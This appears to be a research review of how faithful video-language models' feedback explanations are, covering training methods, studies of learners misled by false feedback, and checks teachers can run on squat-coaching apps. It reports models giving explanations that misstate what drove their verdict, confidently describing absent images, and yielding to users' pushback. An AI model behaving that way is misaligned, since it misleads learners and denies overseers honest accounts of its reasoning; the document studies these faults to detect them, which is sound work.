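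This judge doesn't see the video either. If the question is whether a woman turns back, the observation "she turns back" supports the answer "yes" whether the model saw it or guessed it. Jiang and colleagues report that the observations contain enough information for the reasoning that follows, but the model could still have taken its answer from the frames, which remain in its input while it reasons.

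Huang, Gao and Wei (2026), in *Video Evidence to Reasoning*, build the separation into the model itself. In their method, Chain of Evidence, an added module uses the question to compress the video into a short list of features, and the language model receives only this list. It then writes the relevant time ranges, a draft of its reasoning that refers to them, and an answer. After fine-tuning, the model is rewarded for three things:

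- how well its time ranges match the annotated ones
- how well the times in its draft match the time ranges it listed
- whether the answer is correct.

The first part rewards citing the right moments. The second checks only that the model is consistent with itself, so a model that lists the wrong two seconds and then cites them in its draft gets full credit on that part.

The design limits what the answer can depend on, since all visual information has to pass through the compressed features. But each feature is a weighted mixture of all the frames, so it can carry information from moments the model doesn't list. Huang and colleagues present the time ranges as a way to trace each conclusion to its evidence, but they didn't delete those parts of the video to see whether the answer changed.

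They did compare their training with ordinary fine-tuning on chains of thought, using a model with 4 billion parameters:

| Training | Video-MME (general) | MVBench (20 kinds of task) | EventHallusion (invented events) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 71.5% | 67.4% |
| Ordinary chains of thought | 58.6% | 73.7% | 53.1% |
| Chain of Evidence, fine-tuning only | 59.5% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Chain of Evidence with reinforcement learning | 60.7% | 76.5% | 72.2% |

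The largest difference is on invented events, where ordinary chains lowered scores considerably and Chain of Evidence did not. Luo and colleagues found the same pattern. Video-R1, which another team trained on much of the same data without the evidence bonus, scored 51.4% on EventHallusion, compared with 67.3% for the starting model and 70.0% for the model trained with the bonus. The two trained models differ in other ways too, but I think this is the best evidence that these methods make reasoning better grounded.

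Huang and colleagues report larger gains for a model with 8 billion parameters. Those figures are less reliable, because the model's reported Video-MME average of 72.3% doesn't match the 75.6% average of its scores on short, medium and long videos.

### Extra rewards that changed nothing

Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy tried several rewards for individual reasoning steps on CLEVRER's computer-generated collisions. One rewarded boxes that overlapped the reference boxes, and another rewarded steps that matched the reference steps in content and order. A third came closest to rewarding faithfulness, because it measured whether each step mattered to the answer:

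Δ = *p*(right answer | full chain) − *p*(right answer | chain without the step and any steps that depend on it).

A frozen copy of the model calculated these probabilities. Training rewarded steps with Δ above 0.1 and penalized steps with Δ of 0.02 or less.

| Result on CLEVRER | Answer and format rewards only | With the extra rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.0% | 86.7% |
| Overlap between cited and correct boxes (0 to 1) | 0.660 | 0.667 |
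| Extra answers lost when the decisive object is masked throughout | 50 points | 49 points |

None of these differences is convincing. In a comparison of single training runs, the extra rewards seemed to improve the overlap by 0.017, but two runs without those rewards differed by 0.015. Luo et al. and Huang et al. give one figure per model, so some of their smaller gains may also be due to chance.

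Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy got this null result from only two or three runs of 1,000 steps each, so they can't rule out a small effect. They also didn't report the cite gap for the models with extra rewards, so we don't know whether those models' answers came to depend more on the regions they cited.

Training on chains of thought didn't improve accuracy on everyday videos. On NExT-QA, models trained to write chains chose the right option 64% to 65% of the time, compared with 64% to 66% for models trained on the same questions with only the answers. On CLEVRER, the model trained on chains from both datasets was 74% accurate, compared with 91% for its counterpart trained without chains. A developer who trains a model to explain its answers may therefore lose some accuracy, with no assurance that the explanations are faithful.

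### Training on altered reasoning or altered videos

A more direct approach is to change the evidence during training and reward the model for responding correctly. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy did this with text. For half of their fine-tuning examples, they corrupted one step in the chain and penalised the model for still giving the right answer:

penalty = −0.2 × log(1 − *p*(right answer | video, question, corrupted chain)).

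The penalty should make the answer depend on the written reasoning, but its contribution wasn't tested. It also doesn't tie the answer to the cited region, because the corruption changes a step's text but not its box.

The penalty conflicts with Lyu and colleagues' training on corrections, which teaches a model to notice a false statement and recover. If a model has written that a learner's knees stay over the toes when they don't, the penalty teaches it to follow that statement to a wrong verdict, which makes the explanation more faithful but the coaching worse. Training on corrections avoids this if the model writes the correction down, because the learner can then see why the verdict changed.

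Some training methods vary what the model sees or how it responds. Jiang and colleagues note that Video-R1's training rewards sensitivity to the order of events. Gajjar and Subramaniakuppusamy mention CFPO, a 2026 method that uses counterfactual rollouts (responses generated under changed conditions) as a training signal.

For squats, a developer could reward the cite gap directly, but the model might learn to change its verdict whenever a black box covers the place it cited. It would be safer to train on pairs of clips, one showing the knees caving inward and an edited copy showing them staying over the toes, with everything else unchanged. Unlike a masked clip, each clip in the pair has a correct verdict. The developer would reward the model only if it judged both clips correctly and its explanation reflected the change in the knees. Testing faithfulness would then require a different kind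 of change, such as a new caption, because the model could have learned to handle edited knees specifically.

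## What happens to learners who rely on fluent but unfaithful feedback?

No training method so far guarantees that a coach's explanation reflects what led to its verdict, so some learners will receive explanations that don't. Most evidence about how this affects them comes from experiments on timing tasks, sports skills, and tutoring in maths and statistics. Learners in those experiments often followed false feedback, even when they could check it.

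### Does faithfulness matter if the advice is right?

A sceptic can argue that unfaithful explanations don't harm learners if the advice is right. If a learner's knees cave inward and the model writes "push your knees out", the advice helps however the model arrived at it. People misreport their own reasons too. In 1977, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described shoppers who chose among identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the far right, though none of them gave its position as a reason. A human coach may be just as wrong about why a squat looked bad to them, and learners still benefit from coaching.

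An unfaithful explanation can hide when the advice will stop being right. Suppose a model bases its feedback on a learner's squat on the caption "first week of training", which the learner never updates. For five sessions the learner's knees do cave inward, and the feedback is right each time. The learner then fixes the fault, but the model keeps reporting it for the next fifteen sessions. Because the first five comments were correct, the learner has a reason to believe the sixth. A faithful explanation, such as "beginners usually let their knees cave inward", would have revealed from the start that the advice didn't depend on the squat.

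Unfaithful explanations also make it hard for a learner to challenge a verdict. Suppose the model bases its verdict on the clip's caption but cites unsteady knees. A learner who replays the clip and sees steady knees can point this out, and the model may withdraw the sentence about knees. But the caption is still in the input, so the model may keep its verdict and give a new reason.

If a model's comment about a learner's knees is true and the advice helps, it hardly matters for that squat whether the comment came from what the model saw. Faithfulness matters more when a learner relies on the model for months, films in new conditions or can't check the comments. It also matters to someone who wants to contest a rating that has consequences, such as a trainee surgeon's skill level.

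Human coaches can also misreport the reasons for their feedback, but the comparison with video models is weak. A coach who misreports a reason has still watched the squat, and the real reason probably had something to do with the movement, whereas a video model may have based its feedback on a caption. This is a difference of degree, because a learner's reputation can also sway a coach.

Faithfulness alone doesn't protect learners either. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that faithful written reasoning can still make an error hard to spot. A coach could faithfully list forty joint angles, and few learners would notice if one was wrong.

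Much of the sceptic's case therefore depends on whether learners notice when the advice is wrong.

### When feedback contradicts the learner's senses

Augmented feedback is information about a movement that comes from outside the learner's body. In *The Role of Augmented Feedback on Motor Learning*, Moinuddin, Goel and Sethi (2021) distinguish two kinds. Knowledge of results describes the outcome, as when a golf instructor tells a student that the shot went into the right rough. Knowledge of performance describes the movement, as when the instructor says that the backswing was too short. The comment "Your knees cave inward" is also knowledge of performance.

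Most experiments with false feedback have used knowledge of results, because a false number is easy to produce. In a typical task, the learner watches a row of lights come on one after another and tries to complete an arm movement just as the last one lights up. The experimenter then reports how early or late the movement was. The learner also gets information from seeing the lights and feeling the movement. Buekers, Magill and Hall found in 1992 that learners still shifted their timing to suit false reports.

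van Loon, Buekers and colleagues (1998) examined how such reports change the movement itself. They divided 40 people into four groups, which received no results, correct results, results with a false 100 milliseconds added, or 100 trials with correct results followed by 50 with false ones. In the group that switched, recordings of the movement showed that people changed the timing of the part where they extended the arm. A hundred trials of accurate feedback hadn't taught them to ignore the false reports.

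Earlier practice affected how long the harm lasted. In *The Role of Task Experience and Prior Knowledge*, Buekers and Magill (1995) had people practise a timing task for 450 trials. For the first 400, some people received correct results and others received none. Half of each group then began to receive false results without warning. In both groups, the people given false results followed them during practice and in a test one minute later. A week later, only those who had started without results still showed the effect.

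Accurate feedback early may help a learner recover from bad feedback later. A beginner whose first coach is an unreliable app wouldn't have that advantage.

In a second experiment, Buekers and Magill warned people that the results they were given might be wrong. On later tests without feedback, the warning had protected only those who had alternated between practice trials with false results and trials with none. The trials without results may have let them rely on their own senses, but the experiment doesn't show why the combination worked.

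Buekers and Magill conclude that false feedback is more likely to mislead people who are unsure of their own senses. Many people learning to squat are probably unsure, since they can't see their knees from the front and may not know what a caving knee feels like. But a timing error of 100 milliseconds is hard to notice, whereas a learner with a replay can look at the knees, so the timing experiments may overstate how readily learners would accept a false comment about a clear video.

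A soccer experiment came closer to video coaching. Ford, Hodges and Williams (2007), in *Examining action effects in the execution of a skilled soccer kick*, asked 20 expert players to kick a ball over a barrier so that it landed on a target. The players couldn't see the ball after they struck it. One group then watched a video of the true flight, and the other watched a video in which the ball peaked about 75 centimetres lower than it had. Both videos showed the true landing position. The players who saw the false videos began to kick higher than the others, correcting a fault they didn't have.

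Even experts, then, can adjust a well-practised movement to suit false feedback. But these players couldn't check the video against the real ball, because the researchers had blocked their view of it. Ford and colleagues also falsified the pictures, whereas when a video coach is wrong, the recording is usually still accurate. Learners who replay the recording have better evidence against the coach than these players had.

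In *Promoting Motor Learning in Squats through Visual Error Augmented Feedback*, Sprenkels tested whether exaggerating learners' errors helps them learn to squat. A camera system measured whether 34 people's thighs reached parallel, their knees stayed behind their toes, and their knees tracked in line with their feet. Some people saw their errors as they were, and others saw them enlarged. The visual feedback helped with one of the three measures, and there was no evidence that exaggerated errors taught people more than true ones.

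This is only weak evidence about unfaithful feedback, since the errors were real and only their size was false. Sprenkels also describes a rowing study in which a display exaggerated learners' errors without their knowledge. The learners coped when the display enlarged their errors by up to 1.4 times but became confused at 1.6 times. Learners may reject feedback that differs too much from what they feel, but a moderate distortion can go unnoticed.

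### Planted errors in a tutor's answers

Written comments raise a different problem, because fluent language can make a false statement sound well informed. Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested this with a chatbot that taught introductory statistics and was programmed to make specific factual errors. They gave learners an online textbook, a search engine and a button for reporting mistakes, and paid them a small amount for using the button.

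Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) reports that 177 participants had, on average, about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the affected practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% in the group whose chatbot made none.

Part of that gap may come from people copying a wrong answer while using the chatbot, which does less damage than learning something false. But Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered people's belief in their own ability. A learner who fails because of the coach's mistake may conclude that they have no talent for the subject.

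Many participants checked the chatbot only when it seemed to conflict with something they already knew. This works badly for beginners, who have little to compare it with. According to Stevens News, women and people with less prior knowledge had larger drops in performance when they encountered errors. People with less experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report errors. Those who trusted the chatbot less reported errors correctly more often.

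The errors in that study were deliberate, so they can't be used to estimate how often a real tutor misleads people. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 wrote on a statistics mock exam in Munich. About 7% contained an error, even though GPT-4 had received the correct answers. The exam had 70 students, so each received two or three flawed comments on average.

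Some of the errors were minor technical slips, and others misrepresented a concept. A student may notice a slip and ignore it, but a first-term student is unlikely to recognise a wrong explanation that sounds right. This claim about students is an inference, because Herklotz and colleagues assessed the feedback and not its effect on learning. A video coach would probably make more errors than GPT-4 did here, because nobody gives it the correct description of the learner's squat.

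Wrong information can sometimes help learners. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, cite research in which students understood algebra better after working through incorrect solutions and correcting them. They also cite a 2025 study by Steinbach and colleagues suggesting that even very inaccurate feedback from a language model can support learning under certain conditions. But a learner has to notice a mistake to correct it, and most of the participants in Li's study didn't report the mistakes they encountered.

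Warning learners that feedback could be wrong might prompt them to look for mistakes. Nagashima and colleagues told some of 252 pupils in a Tokyo school that the cartoon fox in their maths program could make mistakes. These pupils asked for more hints, 1.09 per step compared with 0.75 for the others, but made about as many errors. The fox never made a mistake, so the experiment couldn't test whether the warning helped pupils catch one.

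The style of feedback also affects whether learners catch its errors. In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with a STEM chatbot, learners detected errors of logic better when the chatbot's replies were shorter. Constant expressions of uncertainty don't show learners which statements to doubt. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

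### Explanations can feel more useful than they are

Even correct explanations may teach less than learners think. Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026), in *Turning Errors into Successes*, taught 400 adults to write equations for problems such as fencing a yard with a gate. After each of three practice problems, each person received one of four kinds of feedback:

- the correct equation
- the correct equation with a general explanation
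- the same explanation plus a few sentences about the person's own error, written by Gemini 3.5 Flash
- a conversation in which Gemini asked guiding questions until the person found the answer or ran out of turns.

People in the three groups that received explanations or guidance rated their feedback more helpful than people who saw only the correct equation did. The difference was 0.45 standard deviations, or roughly 0.34 without the conversation group, which gave the highest ratings. But explaining the answer didn't reliably raise scores on any part of the final test. Explanations may have helped slightly on questions similar to the practice problems, where the difference in their favour had a p-value of 0.094.

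The personal explanations, which most resemble what a video coach offers, did no better than the general ones. People who had guided conversations corrected 64% of their errors during the sessions and scored 0.24 standard deviations higher on similar questions than people who only read explanations, though the sessions took nearly twice as long.

Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It*, found a similar mismatch in 2,648 lesson completions by 885 college students training to be tutors. The learners overwhelmingly rated GPT-3.5's feedback as helpful, but its benefit was significant in only two of the seven lessons (0.28 and 0.33 standard deviations) after adjusting for who chose to use it.

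The two studies show that a developer can't infer from good ratings that learners are improving. For example, users of a squat app could praise its detailed explanations while their knees still cave inward. Neither study deliberately gave learners false explanations, so they don't show that unfaithful ones do harm.

### Does visible reasoning help people catch mistakes?

Learners who can see a model's reasoning might notice when it goes wrong. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with difficult entrance-exam problems in maths, physics and chemistry. The participants had finished high school but mostly couldn't solve the problems themselves. Each saw eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. Each group of 25 participants saw a different kind of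 explanation.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The full chain of thought | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of it | 65% | 52% |
| A separate explanation of why the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

The figures for wrong answers follow from the accuracy that Palod and colleagues report. They conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. The table supports this only in part. The full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only 2, so people who saw it became somewhat better at telling the two apart. Each percentage is also based on only about 100 judgements, so the differences in the last column could be due to chance.

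It is clearer that reading the reasoning didn't protect people, who still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The summary, which is what commercial services usually offer, made little difference either way. Palod and colleagues also cite a study by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw genuine and unfaithful explanations one at a time found both equally trustworthy.

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted specific flaws in reasoning about still images. Each of 800 people saw an image with a short scenario, a model's moral judgement of the scenario and the reasoning behind it. The researchers asked each person whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the judgement, and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

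| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average agreement (1–7) | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planted flaw | 16% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| Important step left out | 39% | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Contradiction | 69% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Invented detail | 66% | 3.4 | 2.2 |

People were much worse at noticing an omission than a contradiction or an invented detail. Park and colleagues also found that omissions were the most common flaw in the reasoning that models produced on their own. Confident wording, such as "without doubt", lowered the odds of people reporting an error by about 39% but didn't change how much they trusted the system. A learner may check a confident explanation less carefully without trusting the system more.

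These detection rates are probably higher than they would be in a coaching app, because the question about errors prompted people to look for them. The omitted steps also left gaps in the argument that a careful reader could notice. An unmentioned caption may leave no such gap, since "Your knees cave inward, so this is a fault" is a complete argument without it.

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people used a chatbot to find information. Those who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot's answer was correct and less accurate when it was wrong.

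People can also mean different things by trust. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, studied children who built their own chatbots. Some of the younger children deliberately made chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because they considered a chatbot reliable if it did what its maker intended. A high trust rating from a young athlete may therefore be weak evidence that the athlete thinks the advice is true.

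### Three ways to mislead a learner

Feedback from a video model could describe a faulty squat as fine, invent a fault in a good one, or recommend the right change for the wrong reason. The evidence for harm is strongest for invented faults.

The soccer players who kicked higher and the people who changed their timing were correcting errors they hadn't made. Feedback about nonexistent errors could also be common in coaching, since the models in the *FormCoach* tests often named faults that an expert hadn't. It is still an inference that a false sentence would have the same effect as a false number or video. A learner who believes a false sentence might push the knees too far outward or spend weeks on a problem that doesn't exist. The experiments show that people adjust their movements in response to false feedback, but they don't show that people get hurt as a result.

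The evidence on false reassurance is less direct, although many models lean towards calling an attempt correct. Carter, Smith and Ste-Marie (2015), in *Judgments of learning are significantly higher following feedback*, compared people given feedback on their better attempts with people given it on their worse ones. Those who heard about their better attempts thought they had learned more, but they hadn't. That feedback was true, and false praise might inflate confidence further.

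In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices worked on machine-learning problems with one of two chatbots. Both chatbots had the same information, but one tended to agree with the novices' misconceptions. The study concludes that such agreement misleads novices. A learner who hears "correct form" will probably stop looking for the fault and practise it until it becomes a habit, though this is an inference.

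Feedback is hardest to judge when it gives a correct instruction for a wrong reason. The coach described earlier wrongly blamed lifted heels but also told the learner to push the knees out, which improves the squat. The learner now believes the heels were the problem, and may watch only the heels when trying a lunge or a heavier squat. If the knees cave inward again while the heels stay flat, the learner may think nothing is wrong.

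When a coach gives a reason that is true but did not produce its verdict, the learner ends up with a correct belief about the squat but too much trust in the coach. If the verdict came from a caption, the learner may then trust the coach with a new exercise where the caption does not help.

None of the experiments above isolates the effect of a wrong reason. The statistics chatbot's errors could change the answer as well as the reason. Some evidence suggests the harm could be small. In the equation experiment by Asher and colleagues, even correct explanations made no reliable difference on problems that went beyond the ones people had practised. If learners carry little of a true explanation over to new problems, they may carry over little of a false one too. But those were short sessions with beginners, and someone who reads the same wrong reason after every workout might remember it better.

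The central question about video coaches also remains open, because none of these experiments gave learners a video model's comments and varied whether the comments were faithful. The basketball study of *ViSTAR* measured how players moved after receiving generated feedback, but it didn't compare the effects of true and false reasons.

A trial could test this with squats. Every learner would have the same fault and be told to push their knees out. One group would read the true reason for the instruction, and the other would read a false reason about the heels. A week later, the researchers would film everyone doing a squat and then a lunge, without feedback. If the group given the false reason did worse only in the lunge, that reason would have harmed their ability to apply the instruction to a new exercise. To test unfaithfulness separately, the researchers could give everyone true comments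 about their knees, but base some learners' comments on the caption alone. They would then check whether those learners noticed that the comments stayed the same after their knees improved.

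## How can teachers and developers check such feedback before relying on it?

Learners often follow false feedback even when they could check it, so someone should test a coaching app before learners depend on it. A teacher can do much of this testing with a phone's video editor, without access to the model's internals. Suppose the app writes "Fault: your right knee caves inward at 2.1 seconds" about a learner's squat.

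| Check | A pass | A failure |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same clip several times | The same fault comes back each time. The feedback is stable, though it may be consistently wrong. | The fault or verdict changes. No single explanation deserves much trust. |
| Send a blank or unrelated clip | The app replies that it can't see a squat. It notices when the evidence is missing altogether. | The app comments on the knee. It can write such comments without seeing a learner. |
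| Send a correct squat with the same caption | The complaint disappears. It depends on something that differs between the clips. | The complaint returns. It comes from the caption or from habit, or the model can't see the difference. |
| Cut out the moment at 2.1 seconds | The complaint disappears, but survives a cut of equal length elsewhere. The verdict depends on that moment. | The complaint survives. Either the fault is visible at other times or the cited moment didn't matter. |
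| Mirror the clip | The verdict stays and "right knee" becomes "left knee". The side probably comes from the picture. | The app still blames the right knee, so the side was probably a guess. |
| Ask neutrally, then with a claim such as "my knees stayed out" | The verdict stays the same. That claim didn't sway it. | The verdict follows the claim. The learner is hearing their own opinion back. |

The evidence behind these checks comes mainly from general videos and still images, not from coaching apps.

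### Repeat the request before changing anything

Repeated runs on an unchanged clip show how much the verdict varies by chance. If an app gives its usual verdict in only 80% of those runs, a teacher who makes five irrelevant changes and tests each one once has a 67% chance of seeing at least one unusual verdict (1 − 0.8^5), even if the changes have no effect. It is better to run each version several times and compare how often the verdict differs from the usual one.

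Each run should start in a new conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may repeat it. An app may also return a stored result for a file it has already processed, in which case perfect agreement between runs is not evidence that the model is consistent.

### Blank clips and missing knees

*MIRAGE* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions about images in 20 subject areas without supplying the images. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. With the kind of extra instructions researchers often use in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

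Those models date from 2025, but newer ones still have the problem. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, models noticed that a clip was blank much more readily than they noticed that an ordinary clip lacked the answer. A teacher should therefore also send one clip of an empty gym and another of a squat filmed with the knees out of the picture. The squat clip is closest to what learners will upload by accident.

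When a teacher tests a model by withholding the video, the request shouldn't mention that anything is missing. Asadi and colleagues found that models scored lower when told to guess without an image than when the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing, so a warning changes the behaviour the teacher wants to test.

The content of the app's invented feedback is also informative. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to diagnose each of several nonexistent medical images, diseases were more common in its answers than normal findings. A coaching app biased toward finding faults may likewise invent them. The researchers suggest comparing a model's answers with and without the picture, since answers that hardly change can't depend much on it. If "your knee caves inward" appears in 12 of 20 replies to real squats and 12 of 20 replies to blank clips, the comment gives a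 learner no information about their squat.

Asking the model whether it could see well enough is a poor substitute for these tests. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested whether models can predict how a missing image or text would affect their answers. Restoring the missing input changed the answer on a median of up to 70% of inputs per task, but the models rarely predicted a change. When they did report that their input was insufficient, they were often right. A teacher therefore has good reason to take a warning like "I can't see your knees" seriously, but no reason to be reassured when the model gives no warning.

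### Changing the squat, the moment or the side

The correct squat should come from the same learner, in the same clothes and in front of the same camera. If the teacher sends a clip of an expert in another gym, the complaint may disappear because the gym changed. If the complaint also appears for the correct squat, changing the caption can show whether the caption caused it.

Teachers can do a simple version of the masking test by cutting the cited moment out of the clip and checking whether the feedback changes. A separate cut elsewhere in the original clip provides a comparison, since any cut can change which frames the model receives. As with masking, removing one moment proves little about a fault that is visible throughout.

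Mirroring a clip is a useful check only when the feedback names a side. One mirrored clip isn't enough, because a model that guesses the side will get the swap right half the time. It would get five out of five right only 3% of the time. Mirroring also reverses any writing in the picture and turns a right-handed golf swing into a left-handed one, which may be less common in the model's training data. This makes a changed verdict harder to interpret for a golf swing than for a squat.

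### Arguing with the coach

A leading question may sway a model more after its verdict than before it. On general videos, *Flattery in Motion* found that models gave in more when a user rejected their correct answer than when a user endorsed a wrong one (average susceptibility scores of 30.94 and 26.75). Some models were swayed more by a polite suggestion than by a blunter one, so mild wording is worth testing too.

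For a squat with a real knee fault, the teacher could ask "how was my form?", then "I think my knees stayed out, how was my form?", and then reply "no, my knees were fine" to a correct verdict. The verdict should stay the same throughout. The teacher should also object to a wrong verdict, because a model that never changes its verdict may be ignoring the clip just as much as one that always does.

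### How many clips are enough?

Suppose a teacher tests the model on 10 faulty squats and 10 good ones, and it flags 7 of the faulty ones and 4 of the good ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.65, so it looks fairly useful for coaching.

But a model that picked 11 of the 20 clips at random would do as well about 18% of the time, because 31,060 of the 167,960 possible selections include at least 7 of the 10 faulty clips.

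The result is also fragile. If one more faulty squat and one fewer good squat had received a flag, the chance would have been 3.5%. One change in each group in the other direction would have made it 50%. So 20 clips settle little, either for or against the app. The same flagging rates would be more convincing with more clips:

| Clips | Faulty squats flagged | Good squats flagged | Chance that random flagging does at least this well |
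|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 18% |
| 40 | 14 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 6% |
| 80 | 28 of 40 | 16 of 40 | under 1% |

Even a test on 80 clips would show only that the model beats chance. If the model flags 70% of faulty squats and 40% of good ones, a learner who does 30 faulty squats and 70 good ones would get 21 correct flags and 28 false ones.

The calculation assumes that the two groups differ only in the fault. If all the faulty clips come from beginners and all the good ones from the teacher, the model can separate them without using any information about the knee. Repeated clips of one learner are also weaker evidence of how well the app will work for others. The teacher should write down each fault before reading the app's feedback, then count how many of the seven correct flags name the right fault. Otherwise, the teacher could easily accept a plausible but wrong reason.

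Few teachers will film 80 squats, but developers can, and they can rerun the whole set whenever the underlying model changes. They can also build safeguards into the product.

### Comments linked to the clip

The most direct safeguard is to let learners see what a comment refers to. *TactiPlay* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that reviews amateur badminton matches and attaches video clips to each problem it reports. Sixteen players each reviewed one of their matches with TactiPlay and another with a report and statistics but no clips attached to individual comments.

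The players wrote down 79 problems and ideas for improvement after using TactiPlay, and 44 after the ordinary report. Two professional players, who didn't know which system had prompted which entry, rated the TactiPlay entries as more concrete, easier to act on and better matched to the footage. Twelve of the 16 players started from TactiPlay's written report and then checked it against the clips or a map of the court. With the ordinary report, only six worked from the text, and one complained of forgetting which rally a comment referred to.

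The clips also exposed mistakes. One player noticed that the system gave an interception as the cause when the shuttle had gone out, and began to question the analysis. Such doubts may partly explain why players didn't rate TactiPlay's feedback as significantly more credible, even though they found it more helpful. That is a good sign for a safeguard, because people should trust the feedback less when the video contradicts it.

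A trained annotator spent about 25 minutes on each eight-minute match correcting labels such as the type of shot and who won the rally, so the study doesn't show that the system works on raw video. Chen and colleagues didn't check every diagnosis or measure whether the players' game improved. They also compared whole systems, so the links may not account for all of the difference. A learner can use a linked clip to check whether a comment is grounded, but can't use it to check whether the comment is faithful.

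### Saying less when the system is unsure

A coaching system can also withhold predictions when its confidence in them is low. In those cases, the surgical feedback system described earlier gives GPT-4o a placeholder that marks the evidence as missing.

Even in the 307 of 1,405 cases where the system was most confident, Nasriddinov and colleagues found only 42% of the feedback admissible. Across all the cases, 33% of the feedback with the predictions was admissible. Some of the difference may come from leaving out harder cases.

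High confidence also doesn't guarantee good advice. Of 1,365 pieces of feedback that the researchers inspected, 37 were unsafe or the opposite of the trainer's instruction, and 31 of those involved an instruction such as "stop" or "don't buzz". The system's predictions cannot represent "don't", so it could be confident about the instrument and the tissue and still recommend the wrong action.

Even with the placeholder, GPT-4o can write a fluent comment based on the frames alone. A squat coach would be safer if it withheld the comment and asked for another clip filmed from the front. The developer would need to check that the confidence score is lower when the model is wrong, because a confident tone doesn't show whether the model is right.

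### An expert's video instead of a reason

Another option is to show the learner how to do the movement instead of giving a written diagnosis. In *SportSkills*, Ashutosh, Wu and Grauman (2026) collected more than 638,000 instructional clips from YouTube and trained a video model to choose clips that address the mistakes in a learner's video. A basketball player with a poor shot would see a coach demonstrating a better one.

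Professional coaches rated how relevant the candidate clips were in 451 pairings of a learner's video with an instructional video. When a coach rated one clip above another, the model agreed with that order 64.4% of the time for soccer, 64.1% for climbing and 56.3% for basketball, where guessing would score 50%. The results don't measure whether learners improved.

The advice in the clip comes from a real coach, so the model can't invent a sentence about the learner's knees. But choosing a clip about knees still implies that the knees are the problem, and the learner gets no stated reason to check. Some clips in the collection are also mislabeled, so a learner could end up copying an incorrect demonstration. A video model sorted the clips into correct demonstrations, incorrect demonstrations and clips that didn't show the skill, and the researchers agreed with 91% of the 200 labels they checked.

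### A person who reviews every message

The best evidence for human review comes from a text tutor for maths rather than a video coach. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools. When a pupil got a question wrong, LearnLM, a model trained for teaching, drafted messages to the pupil, and one of 17 human tutors approved, edited or replaced each message before the pupil saw it.

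The tutors approved 76.4% of the 3,617 drafts after changing at most two characters. Among their other edits, about 44% adjusted the pace, often because the pupil was getting frustrated with more questions, and about 20% changed the tone, so most of these edits weren't about facts.

The tutors later found five factual errors and nothing harmful in the 926 drafts they had changed. This count may leave out mistakes that a tutor overlooked and approved.

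Pupils answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after a reviewed LearnLM session, 60.7% after a session with a human tutor alone, and 56.2% after only a prewritten hint. The difference between reviewed LearnLM and human tutoring could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to +12.4 percentage points, so reviewed AI tutoring may have been better or about the same. No group used LearnLM without review, so we can't tell from the trial how much the review contributed.

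An AI squat coach would be harder to supervise than LearnLM. LearnLM received the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception, and a maths teacher can check its short messages by reading them. A reviewer checking "your right knee caves inward" has to watch the clip, perhaps in slow motion, and still can't tell from the text whether the knee affected the model's verdict. Human review makes most sense where a mistake could do serious harm, as in surgical training, or for a sample of an app's feedback.

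### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act classes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes in education and vocational training as high-risk, so they must meet requirements on risk management, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), these rules apply from 2 December 2027, with exceptions for many systems already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page, the rules cover feedback that informs grades but not a pronunciation tool whose feedback only learners use, so they probably wouldn't cover a personal squat app. For certain decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, Article 86, reproduced in Prighter's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the decision's main elements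 from the organisation using the system. The article doesn't explicitly require the model's own text to be faithful, though a trainee could argue that an explanation giving the wrong reasons isn't meaningful.
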